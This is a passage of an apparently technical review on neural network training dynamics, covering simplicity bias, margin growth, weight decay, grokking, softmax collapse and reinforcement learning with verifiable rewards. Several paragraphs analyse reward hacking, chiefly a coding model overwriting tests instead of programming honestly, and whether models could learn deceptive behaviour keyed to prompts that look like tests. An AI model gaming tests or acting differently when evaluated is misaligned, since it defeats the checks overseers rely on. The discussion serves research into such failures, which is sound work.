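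Their simplest example is a set of points in the plane, in two interlocking classes that only a curved boundary can separate. A network with 500 hidden units learned that boundary, using both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Training for longer did not bring back the curved boundary, and neither did weight penalties, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

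The cause lies in the log loss, also called cross-entropy. Let $m$ be the *margin* on an example, a number that is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the size of its slope is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \approx e^{-m} \quad \text{for large } m.$$

The slope of the logistic loss has a magnitude of 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.0067 at 5 and about 0.000045 at 10. It multiplies the gradient of every weight, including the weights that could learn the complex feature. Once the simple feature has brought an example to a margin of 10, that example pushes the network towards the complex feature about 11,000 times more weakly than at a margin of 0.

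The simple feature's own growth slows for the same reason. If the margin $m$ starts at zero and grows at the rate $e^{-m}$, then $m = \ln(1+t)$ at time $t$, so reaching a margin of 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this slow process leads for linear classifiers trained on classes that a linear boundary can separate. The weights grow in proportion to $\ln t$ and the loss falls as $1/t$. Meanwhile, the boundary turns towards the *maximum-margin* position, which leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples, because those examples have the largest remaining errors and eventually dominate the gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as enlarging the weights while slowly rotating their direction.

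For almost every dataset, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as $1/\ln t$. Halving it means squaring the training time, from a thousand steps to a million, then from a million to a trillion. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why training can continue to improve a classifier long after it has stopped making mistakes on the training set. If the maximum-margin solution uses a feature that the network does not yet use, the network will eventually learn to use it, though this may take an extremely long time.

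To estimate how long, suppose a linear classifier starts with zero weights and two features each predict every label, one with strength 1 and the other with strength 0.1. The weaker feature represents a complex feature whose eigenvalue, which set the learning speed in the last section, is a hundred times smaller. Each weight's gradient is proportional to its feature's strength, so the complex feature always contributes 1/101 of the total margin. With the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which resembles the log loss at large margins, the total margin at time $t$ is $\ln(1+1.01t)$.

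On its own, the complex feature would contribute a margin of 1 after about 172 units of time. Alongside the simple feature, it contributes that much only when the total margin reaches 101, which takes about $7\times10^{43}$ units, far longer than any feasible training run.

Whether this is delay or prevention also depends on which behaviour is measured. If a new input lacks the simple feature, the complex one determines the network's answer, and the network becomes more confident in that answer with further training. If both features are present at their usual strengths but disagree, the simple one outweighs the complex one by 100 to 1 throughout training, however long it lasts.

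Larger steps can shorten the wait. If the step size grows in inverse proportion to the loss, the total margin in this example rises steadily and reaches 101 in about 100 units of time, but the 100-to-1 ratio between the features stays the same. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines whether variable step sizes can speed up convergence to the maximum margin, and its experiments suggest that the benefit might extend to neural networks.

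In a nonlinear network, the maximum-margin solution may leave out the complex features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove this for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. If one feature separates the classes linearly and the others only nonlinearly, training converges to a solution that uses the linear feature alone. This holds for any number of nonlinear features, even when one of them could classify the data perfectly. Because the theorem concerns the limit of infinite training, the bias prevents the network from using the nonlinear features rather than only delaying their use.

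Shah and colleagues had expected a large-margin network to use every available feature, since that leaves the most room between the boundary and the data. But the margin in the theorem measures confidence relative to the size of the network's weights. A linear feature can give the same confidence with smaller weights, because a slab needs several hidden units that partly cancel one another.

The proof also applies only when the features are independent of one another within each class, the linear feature separates the classes by a sufficiently wide gap, and training converges. It does not cover deeper networks. But Morwani and colleagues also trained networks on three real image datasets and found that the networks' outputs depended on only a small part of the input space, although the rest contained enough information to classify the images well.

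### How a penalty makes the suppression permanent

A penalty on large weights, often called *weight decay*, can leave out slow features as well as rare examples.

The clearest case is *ridge regression*, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Take one component of the target with eigenvalue $\lambda$ and true size $c$. For the network's output to have size $a$ along that component, its weights have to change by an amount whose square is $a^2/\lambda$, so slow components are also expensive ones. With penalty strength $\mu$, training minimises

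$$\frac{1}{2}(a-c)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\frac{a^2}{\lambda}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\,c.$$

With $\mu = 0.01$, a component with $\lambda = 1$ keeps 99% of its true size, and one with $\lambda = 0.0001$ keeps 1%. This fraction has the same formula as the learning rate under preconditioning in the last section, but here it gives the final size, which further training does not change.

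The penalty also makes training look finished early. Without it, the component with $\lambda = 0.0001$ needs about 46,000 units of time to reach 99% of its true size. With it, the component levels off at 1% of its true size, approaching that limit at the faster rate $\lambda+\mu$ and nearly reaching it after a few hundred units. The training curve would flatten early, and its shape would not show that the penalty had suppressed a component.

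Stopping an unpenalised run early has almost the same effect as the penalty. After time $t$, the network has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of each component. At $t = 1/\mu = 100$, it has learned practically all of the component with $\lambda = 1$ and about 1% of the one with $\lambda = 0.0001$. If training continues to $t = 10{,}000$, the unpenalised network learns 63% of the slow component, while the penalised one stays at 1%. The penalised network can learn most of that component only with a smaller penalty. At $\mu = 0.000001$, it eventually learns 99%.

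The step-size limit from the last section can also rule out solutions, because gradient descent cannot stably settle where the loss has curvature above $2/\eta$.

In the ridge calculation, each component's final size depends only on its own eigenvalue, so one feature does not suppress another. Under the log loss, the features do compete. The earlier classifier has features of strength 1 and 0.1. With a penalty of $\mu = 0.01$ added to its exponential loss, the complex feature's contribution to the margin settles at about 0.57 if it is the only feature available. If the simple feature is also available, the total margin settles at about 3.4, and the complex feature contributes only 0.034. The simple feature therefore reduces the complex one's final contribution by a factor of about 17, and further training does not restore it.

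Pezeshki and colleagues prove a more general form of this for very wide networks in the lazy regime. They say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second in the final solution of penalised training. They show that when two features differ in strength and their effects on the examples overlap slightly, the stronger starves the weaker.

They also propose a remedy, *spectral decoupling*, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This discourages the network from growing ever more confident based on the simple feature, so it can still learn other features. In the example with two interlocking classes, it restored the curved boundary. The same architecture and data can therefore produce either solution, depending on the penalty.

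### What longer training and more data change

Tsoy and Konstantinov tested longer training on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. They paired each of the ten digits with one class of photographs and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for 256 epochs. At intervals, they measured how well a linear classifier could identify the photographs from the network's last layer of features. For this test they paired digits and photographs at random, so the digit gave no help.

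Accuracy rose quickly, then stopped improving at about 45%. The same training on the photographs alone reached about 90%. Between epochs 64 and 256, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points when the linear classifier had a mild penalty on its weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. The information about the photographs was still in that layer, but it had become weaker relative to everything else there.

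A logarithmic delay could also produce this plateau, since going from 64 to 256 epochs raises $\ln t$ only from 4.2 to 5.5. The decline is harder to explain as a delay, but Tsoy and Konstantinov's theory of two-layer networks may explain it. If a network starts from very small weights, its hidden units cluster early around a few directions set by the data. For one family of datasets, the network eventually loses every feature outside those directions, provided that a four-unit version of the network converges as their experiments suggest.

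Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also found that longer training favoured the simple feature in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, a follow-up to the work on untrained networks. They designed new activation functions using two nested training loops. The inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and the outer loop adjusted the function's shape to improve validation accuracy. On collages of digits and photographs, ReLU networks used only the digits and identified the photographs no better than chance. An activation function optimised for the photographs moved the network towards using them.

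This fits the earlier finding that the bias depends on the activation function. But the outer loop used validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, and these provided information about the desired feature that the ordinary training set did not. Accuracy on the photographs also stayed below that of a network trained on them alone. With enough training steps, the networks still came to rely mainly on the simpler feature, so Teney and colleagues had to stop training early to preserve more of the effect.

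A network learns a complex feature when the simple one leaves enough of the answer undecided. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) paired each digit with more than one class of photograph. The digit 1, for example, appeared with either an automobile or a cat, and the network had to identify which. On test images that combined digits and photographs freely, it labelled 99.73% of those with a 1 as either automobile or cat. When a 1 appeared with a dog, it chose cat 99% of the time. The network used the digit to narrow the options and the photograph to choose between them. It largely ignored the photograph when the digit alone determined the label.

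The network learned only as much about the photographs as it needed. It could tell vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time, close to the 98.30% of a network trained on photographs alone. But it often confused automobiles with trucks and cats with dogs, which the digits had distinguished during training. Du then retrained the last layer on data in which the digits no longer indicated the class. Accuracy on the four classes rose from 49.24% to 68.12%, well below the 87.75% of the photograph-only network. The earlier layers probably lacked some of these distinctions too, so giving more weight to existing features could not fully recover them.

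In Du's experiment, the digit left a choice open on every image, whereas the simple feature in Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset failed on only a tenth of the examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate how much unresolved error is enough. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts: the rule, and whatever information the rule leaves out. For a dataset of $N$ examples, the total length is

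$$L(\text{rule}) + N \times (\text{average bits per label, given the rule}).$$

A simple rule has a small first term, and an accurate one a small second term. The complex rule becomes the shorter description once

$$N > \frac{\text{extra bits needed to describe the complex rule}}{\text{bits it saves per example}}.$$

If a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch to it comes at 10,000 examples. If the simple feature already predicts every label perfectly, the complex rule saves nothing, and more data of the same kind will never cause a switch.

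The formula may also explain the noisy slab experiment. The linear feature left a tenth of the labels undecided, and each of these takes about one bit to specify, so learning a slab rule would save roughly 0.1 bits per example. Memorising the exceptions also takes about one bit each. For a small dataset, that is fewer bits than the slab rule needs, but the total grows with the dataset, while the slab rule takes the same number of bits at any size. The formula therefore predicts that networks would learn the slab rule from a large enough version of the same data.

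To test the theory, Marty and colleagues used images of handwritten digits in which the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark could each help predict the label. They estimated the complexity of each rule by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative and adding up the excess errors made while learning it. They then trained new networks on all the features together, using datasets of different sizes, and recorded the sizes at which the networks began to rely more on one feature than another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched more gradually than predicted.

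In this account, the preferred rule depends on the number of examples, $N$, but not on training time. Training longer on the same images does not change $N$, so the preferred rule stays the same. The theory assumes a learner that always finds the shortest description, so it cannot be used to predict how long a real network would take to find it.

More data also did not always lead the networks to the feature a designer would want. In one set of experiments, they moved from colour to the digit's shape, which was more reliable, as the dataset grew. In another, they moved from shape to the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better but could fail on images from a new source. Adding more watermark patterns made the watermarks harder to learn and delayed that switch.

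## What do grokking and other late jumps show about the solutions long training finds?

The compression account predicts which rule a network should learn from a given amount of data, but a network can use a different rule for most of its training. The clearest example is *grokking*, in which accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after the network has fitted the training examples.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered the effect while training small transformers to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (8 + 9 = 5 modulo 12). In the best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network fitted the training half in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about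 step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only after close to a million steps. Anyone stopping at step 50,000 could easily have concluded that the network would never generalise.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues trained on 25–30% of the table and found that each percentage point they removed increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. If that trend held for ten points, generalisation would take 29 to 58 times as long. The time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed. On one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table. It is unclear whether generalisation was prevented in that case or only delayed further.

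### What the network builds during the plateau

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network computes after it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted these quickly, and its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

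The finished network treats addition as rotation. It represents the number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $2\pi k a/113$, for a few values of the frequency $k$, and does the same for $b$. It then combines them using identities such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$

which gives the sine and cosine of the angle for $a+b$. Finally, it scores each candidate answer $c$ by adding up waves that all peak at the correct answer:

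$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}.$$

A single wave can leave the correct answer almost tied with a wrong one. The wave with $k=1$, for example, has height 1 at the correct answer and 0.998 at the next number. If the network's five waves all peak at 1, they add up to 5 at the correct answer and about −2 at the next number.

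Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network depends on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from its outputs made the loss much worse, while removing all the other frequencies improved it. They then tracked the mechanism during training with two measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and *excluded loss* is its loss on the training data when they are removed.

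During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, its training and test losses barely moved while the rotation mechanism grew. Restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, so the network was relying increasingly on rotation, even for pairs it had already memorised. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution, and test loss dropped suddenly.

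The network was therefore making steady progress for about 8,000 epochs while its accuracy barely improved, so a flat accuracy curve is poor evidence that training has finished. The two measures would not have helped anyone forecast the jump, because the researchers needed the finished network to identify the frequencies. They write that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

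Other networks learn related solutions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures and also uses periodic features. The details depend on the architecture. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), simple one-layer networks used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The same paper recounts a proof that the rotation solution maximises the margin. According to the theory in the last section, the log loss slowly pushes linear classifiers towards maximum-margin solutions.

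### Why the network switches

Once a network has fitted its training data, weight decay can still favour one solution over another. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a mechanism more *efficient* if it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. They argue that grokking occurs when the general mechanism is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. The network memorises first, then gradually shifts to the general mechanism because this lowers the weight-decay penalty.

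The amount of data matters for the same reason as in the compression account, except that solutions are now compared by squared weight instead of bits. If memorising takes 0.05 units of squared weight per example and rotation takes 100 units in total, the two take the same amount at 2,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call the number of examples at which the two are equal the *critical dataset size*.

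They tested this by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough real data that they relied almost entirely on rotation. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while the networks using rotation did not.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a general solution. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until they were 100% accurate, then continued training on a small part of the same table. When that part was below the critical size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to near zero, which they call *ungrokking*. The networks saw no new examples, and those that remained still fit the rotation solution. On the theory's account, the networks lost it because memorising so few examples takes smaller weights. As predicted, the critical size did not depend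 on the strength of the weight decay.

Just above the critical size, training can stall. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, some networks stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and at least six were still there when training ended. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the unfinished runs would have got further with more time. Below the critical size, their theory gives no reason to expect a switch. In a simplified simulation, a general mechanism that was slower to learn and less efficient never grew. Shrinking the dataset can therefore lengthen the delay steeply and eventually prevent generalisation.

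Efficiency cannot be the full explanation, because Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the division run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent has other, weaker biases that favour the general mechanism.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, explain why the switch is sudden. They study networks that start with large weights, scaled up by a factor $\alpha$, and train with a small weight decay $\lambda$. Weight decay shrinks the starting weights in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$, so they return to ordinary size at

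$$t \approx \frac{\ln \alpha}{\lambda}.$$

Before that time, the network is large enough to fit the data with relatively tiny changes to its weights, as in the lazy regime. Afterwards, it has to change the direction of its weights to keep fitting the data, and it moves towards a solution with the smallest weights or the largest margin. Lyu and colleagues prove that the transition is sharp for a broad family of networks, but their proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

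The number of steps also depends on the learning rate $\eta$. Weight decay alone takes $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to shrink the weights by a factor of $e$. Lyu and colleagues' ReLU network for modular addition used $\eta = 0.002$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, which gives five million steps. It fitted the training data within a million steps and generalised after about ten million. Nanda and colleagues used $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, which gives 1,000 steps, and their network generalised after about 10,000. The optimisers and architectures also differed, but this suggests that much of the delay in grokking is the time weight decay takes to act.

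The late solution can generalise worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple classifier that is biased towards spreading its weight over many inputs early in training and towards concentrating it on a few later. When the label depended on only three of 100,000 inputs, the classifier generalised late, as in ordinary grokking. When the label depended on a broad combination of inputs, with a wide gap between the classes, the classifier reached 100% test accuracy early, but further training reduced its accuracy to nearly 50%, which is chance. They call this *misgrokking*. Training moved from the early bias to the late one in both cases, and the data determined which of the two generalised.

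Grokking's long delays require particular conditions, so they are less universal than the arithmetic examples suggest, but they don't require a deep network. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used a theory based on the size of the weights to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression.

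### Sharp functions can be cheap

Modular addition is a sharp function, like the modular sums on which Teney and colleagues' ReLU networks failed to generalise. But with enough data, a network can compute it with smaller weights than it would need to memorise the training examples. A function can therefore be complex by the standard of spectral bias but simple by the standard of weight size, so the two standards can lead to different predictions about the outcome of long training.

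Frequency also depends on how one numbers the inputs. Most of the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network are high relative to the maximum of 56 for 113 numbers. But if one renames each number $a$ as $14a$ modulo 113, the wave of frequency 14 becomes a wave of frequency 1. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so its inputs don't indicate which numbering is in use.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular multiplication use only a few frequencies when their solution is analyzed with a Fourier transform suited to multiplication. The networks convert multiplication into addition by working with exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 2 is $2^1$ and 4 is $2^2$, so their product is $2^3$, which is 3. Earlier analyses concluded that networks needed all frequencies to multiply, which made the solution look much more complex than the one for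 addition. The paper attributes that conclusion to the choice of transform.

These results weaken Belrose and Pope's argument that networks are unlikely to learn deceptive behaviour because it is a high-frequency function. A behaviour that changes sharply with the raw text may change smoothly with a feature the network has already learned, such as whether a prompt looks like a test. Grokking shows that sharpness is not enough to rule out such behaviour, but not that the behaviour needs only small weights.

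### Does an exploit resemble the late solution?

If efficiency decides which solution a model ends up with late in training, whether it settles on a given exploit depends on how much more it must store as the number of tasks grows. A coding model that memorises the expected output of every test must store something new for each task, like a network that memorises an addition table, whereas a model that overwrites the tests can use the same rule for every task. A larger and more varied set of tasks should therefore favour overwriting tests over memorising outputs. Measured by reward, overwriting tests even generalises, since it works on any new task with the same loophole.

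Honest programming and overwriting tests both carry over to new tasks, so they would compete on efficiency. Overwriting a file is much easier to describe than writing correct programs, but a pre-trained model already has weights that support programming, so using them may add little complexity. The grokking experiments started from random weights, so they offer no direct evidence about which behaviour training would favour.

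Grokking and other late jumps suggest that a switch driven by weight decay would take a long time. Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses a learning rate of one millionth and a weight decay of 0.1. Decay alone would need ten million steps to shrink the weights by a factor of 2.7, so it would barely change them in a run of a few thousand steps. If an exploit appears late in such a run, weight decay is an unlikely cause. Some reinforcement learning papers call a late jump in reward "grokking", but that jump may come from the policy finally sampling a successful attempt.

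Misgrokking and ungrokking are still relevant to exploits because a model that behaves well on unseen tasks may stop doing so if training continues, as a more efficient rule may fit the same training tasks. The risk should be higher if developers shrink the set of training tasks after the model has learned to do them properly, since a smaller set is easier to memorise.

### When rounding stops learning

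Grokking can also fail because rounding removes the small training signal that the log loss still provides after a network has fitted its data. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1.

The *softmax*, the function that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, involves such a sum. If the correct answer has a margin of $m$ over the others, its probability is

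$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Once $e^{-m}$ is too small to register, the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1, so the loss and the gradient for that answer are exactly zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this *softmax collapse*. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculate that it begins at a margin $m$ of about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic.

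Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when softmax collapse affected a large share of the training examples. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the collapse and let accuracy rise further, while 16-bit arithmetic made the collapse happen sooner. When the training set was 40% of the addition table, collapse came before the network had made any progress on unseen pairs. To check that collapse stopped generalisation by removing gradients, the team set the gradients for correct answers to zero, and generalisation stopped in much the same way.

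They then replaced the softmax with StableMax, which grows linearly instead of exponentially for positive outputs. The networks now grokked on 40% of the table without weight decay, and their weights grew substantially as they did. Grokking therefore does not require shrinking weights, and weight decay is evidently only one way to reach the general solution.

The same training dynamics produce both the delay and the collapse. Once a network has fitted its data, most of each update scales up its outputs. This lowers the loss without changing any prediction, and it raises the margins until rounding errors dominate. When Prieto and colleagues used an optimiser that removes this part of the update, the network generalised without the usual delay. They also removed the delay by representing each number as a random 14-bit string, which made the training pairs harder to memorise.

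Softmax collapse turns a delay into prevention, because more steps of the same procedure do not restore the lost gradient. Gradients for the wrong answers last longer, but at a margin of about 88 they also become too small to store in 32-bit arithmetic. The weaker feature in the last section's two-feature classifier would have needed a total margin of 101, which training in 32-bit arithmetic would never have reached.

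Without the matching gradient for the correct answer, the surviving gradients can also combine with Adam's rescaling to cause sudden spikes in the loss. In one test by Barron and colleagues, on $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay, such a spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. When they rearranged the softmax calculation so that it never adds the tiny term to 1, the same network passed the threshold smoothly and reached 85%. A rounding error had kept the network from a general solution that gradient descent could still find.

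### Plateaus that grow with the size of the leap

In grokking, the network fits the training data early and generalises late. On other tasks, the training loss itself plateaus because the network gets almost no useful signal until it combines several inputs.

*Sparse parity* is the standard example. Each input is a string of $n$ random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones among $k$ particular bits is odd or even. The network has to find those $k$ bits, but any smaller group of bits gives no information about the label. Among 100 bits, there are 161,700 groups of three and about 17 trillion groups of ten.

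Boaz Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary networks can solve small versions of this task. Accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then jumps. The number of steps before the jump grows roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent that rises with $k$. They found that the networks were building the solution during the plateau, as in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, rather than searching at random.

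A toy calculation shows how steady growth can look like no progress. Suppose the network's output is a product of $k$ weights, one for each relevant bit, and that each weight starts at $1/\sqrt{n}$. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the others, so a weight of size $u$ initially grows at the rate $u^{k-1}$. For $k > 2$, the time until the weights approach 1 is about

$$t \approx \frac{n^{(k-2)/2}}{k-2}.$$

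With 100 bits, this is about 50 units of time for $k=4$, 12.5 million for $k=10$ and $6\times10^{16}$ for $k=20$. Nearly all the visible change comes at the very end. At $k=10$, each weight grows by only 9% in the first half of the wait, and the output is then still less than a billionth of its final size.

The wait is much shorter if the network can learn the function in stages. To learn the parity $x_1x_2x_3$, where each bit is 1 or −1, the network has to combine all three bits at once. With the sum $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, it can learn $x_1$ first. The second term then gives a strong signal about $x_2$, and after that the third gives one about $x_3$. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues define a function's *leap* as the largest number of new inputs that a network has to combine at once. The sum has a leap of 1, and a parity of ten bits has a leap of 10.

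For functions of a few random bits, they conjecture that training time grows roughly as $n$ raised to the power of the leap, if the leap is at least 2. With $n = 100$ bits, leaps of 2 and 10 would take on the order of 10,000 and $10^{20}$ steps, respectively. Both times are polynomial in $n$ and so count as delays, but no one could run the longer one. If the leap grows in proportion to $n$, the time grows exponentially.

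The number of parts in a narrow solution therefore matters less than whether each part helps before the others are in place. An exploit that needs five actions is much easier to learn if each action raises the reward a little than if only the full sequence raises it.

### Late jumps in language models

The best-known late jump in language models comes from *induction heads*, which continue patterns that have appeared earlier in a text. If "Clarissa Dalloway" has already appeared in a novel, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" the next time "Clarissa" appears. The mechanism needs two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. One records which word came before each word, and the other, in a later layer, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it.

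*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues (2022). All models with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), when their induction heads formed. A measure of how much earlier text improves the model's predictions rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4, and the later value was similar across model sizes. The heads that record the previous word developed first. A one-layer model cannot build this mechanism because its architecture does not let one head use the output of another, while deeper models build it after enough training.

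Grokking itself is harder to test for during pre-training, because language models see most of their text only once, so there is no fixed training set that a model fits long before it generalises. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for a similar delay in how models learn grammar. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text. Every 100 steps, they tested whether the models gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly different ungrammatical one.

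The team divided the test sentences by whether their key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. On five types of grammatical rule, the models reached 80% accuracy first on sentences with phrases from the training text and only later on the others. To test whether chance could explain this delay, the team also divided the sentences at random 1,000 times. For each rule, the observed delay was significantly longer than in the random divisions in at least two of three training runs with the 60-million-weight model.

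How the team chose these five rules limits what the result shows about grammar in general. They left out rules that the models learned very early or never learned well within the 2,000 steps, then dropped one of the remaining six because it showed no delay. A sentence counted as seen if its phrase appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had started to judge it correctly. Phrases that appear in a sample of web text probably contain more familiar words than those that do not, so the comparison may also reflect how common the phrases are.

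Li and colleagues reported grokking in large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Muckatira and colleagues point out that Li's team defined grokking by training loss alone and tested the models after extra fine-tuning, so the effect may not come from pre-training. Lv and colleagues reported that the ability to copy text develops in a grokking-like way as induction heads form.

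The grammar results are evidence of a short delay, since the gap between the two groups of sentences narrowed during training. In the arithmetic experiments, networks sometimes had to train a thousand times longer to generalise than to fit the data. A language model that keeps receiving new text has less opportunity to settle on memorised answers, because they don't help it predict text it hasn't seen.

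## Can long reinforcement learning find solutions the starting model almost never produces?

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model happens to produce, so even a very long run might just make the model more reliable at what it could already do. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

### Why a group of failures has no effect

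*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model on problems with checkable answers. The model samples several rollouts for each problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common update rule, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. In a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, rollout $i$ has the *advantage*

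$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the weights.

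If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. At $p = 0.001$, this is 1.6% for a group of 16 and 40% for a group of 512. A lone success also gets more weight in the update when the group is larger. But when most groups contain no successes, the average update towards the solution is about $p\sqrt{G-1}$ per rollout, so learning is still proportionally slower for rarer solutions.

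Some recipes don't divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a single success in 16 attempts has an advantage of 0.94 instead of 3.9. A group in which every attempt fails has no effect with or without this division. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five runs that omit the division, on a model with 120 billion weights.

### The case that training only sharpens the starting model

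The main evidence for the sceptical view comes from giving the starting model many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$.

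With many attempts, a model can also reach a correct answer by guessing, so the team read the models' reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The starting model had reasoned validly at least once on 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of its 25. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

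The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. Of 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, a trained model solved 19, and its starting model solved the same 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those.

Longer training widened the gap. Yue and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and measured its success on those same problems:

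| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The model became four times as reliable on the problems it was trained on, but lost the ability to solve about 3% of them. On held-out problems of the same kind, the share solved in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. However, 450 steps is a short run, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let a trained model overtake its starting model.

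A theoretical argument supports the same conclusion. The *support* of a policy is the set of answers it gives a positive probability. If training only redistributes probability among answers the model already samples, it can't add new ones. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument, but its revised version makes a weaker claim than the word "support" suggests. Almost no answer has a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit depends on how many samples are drawn. Even if a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could be as high as 0.037% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

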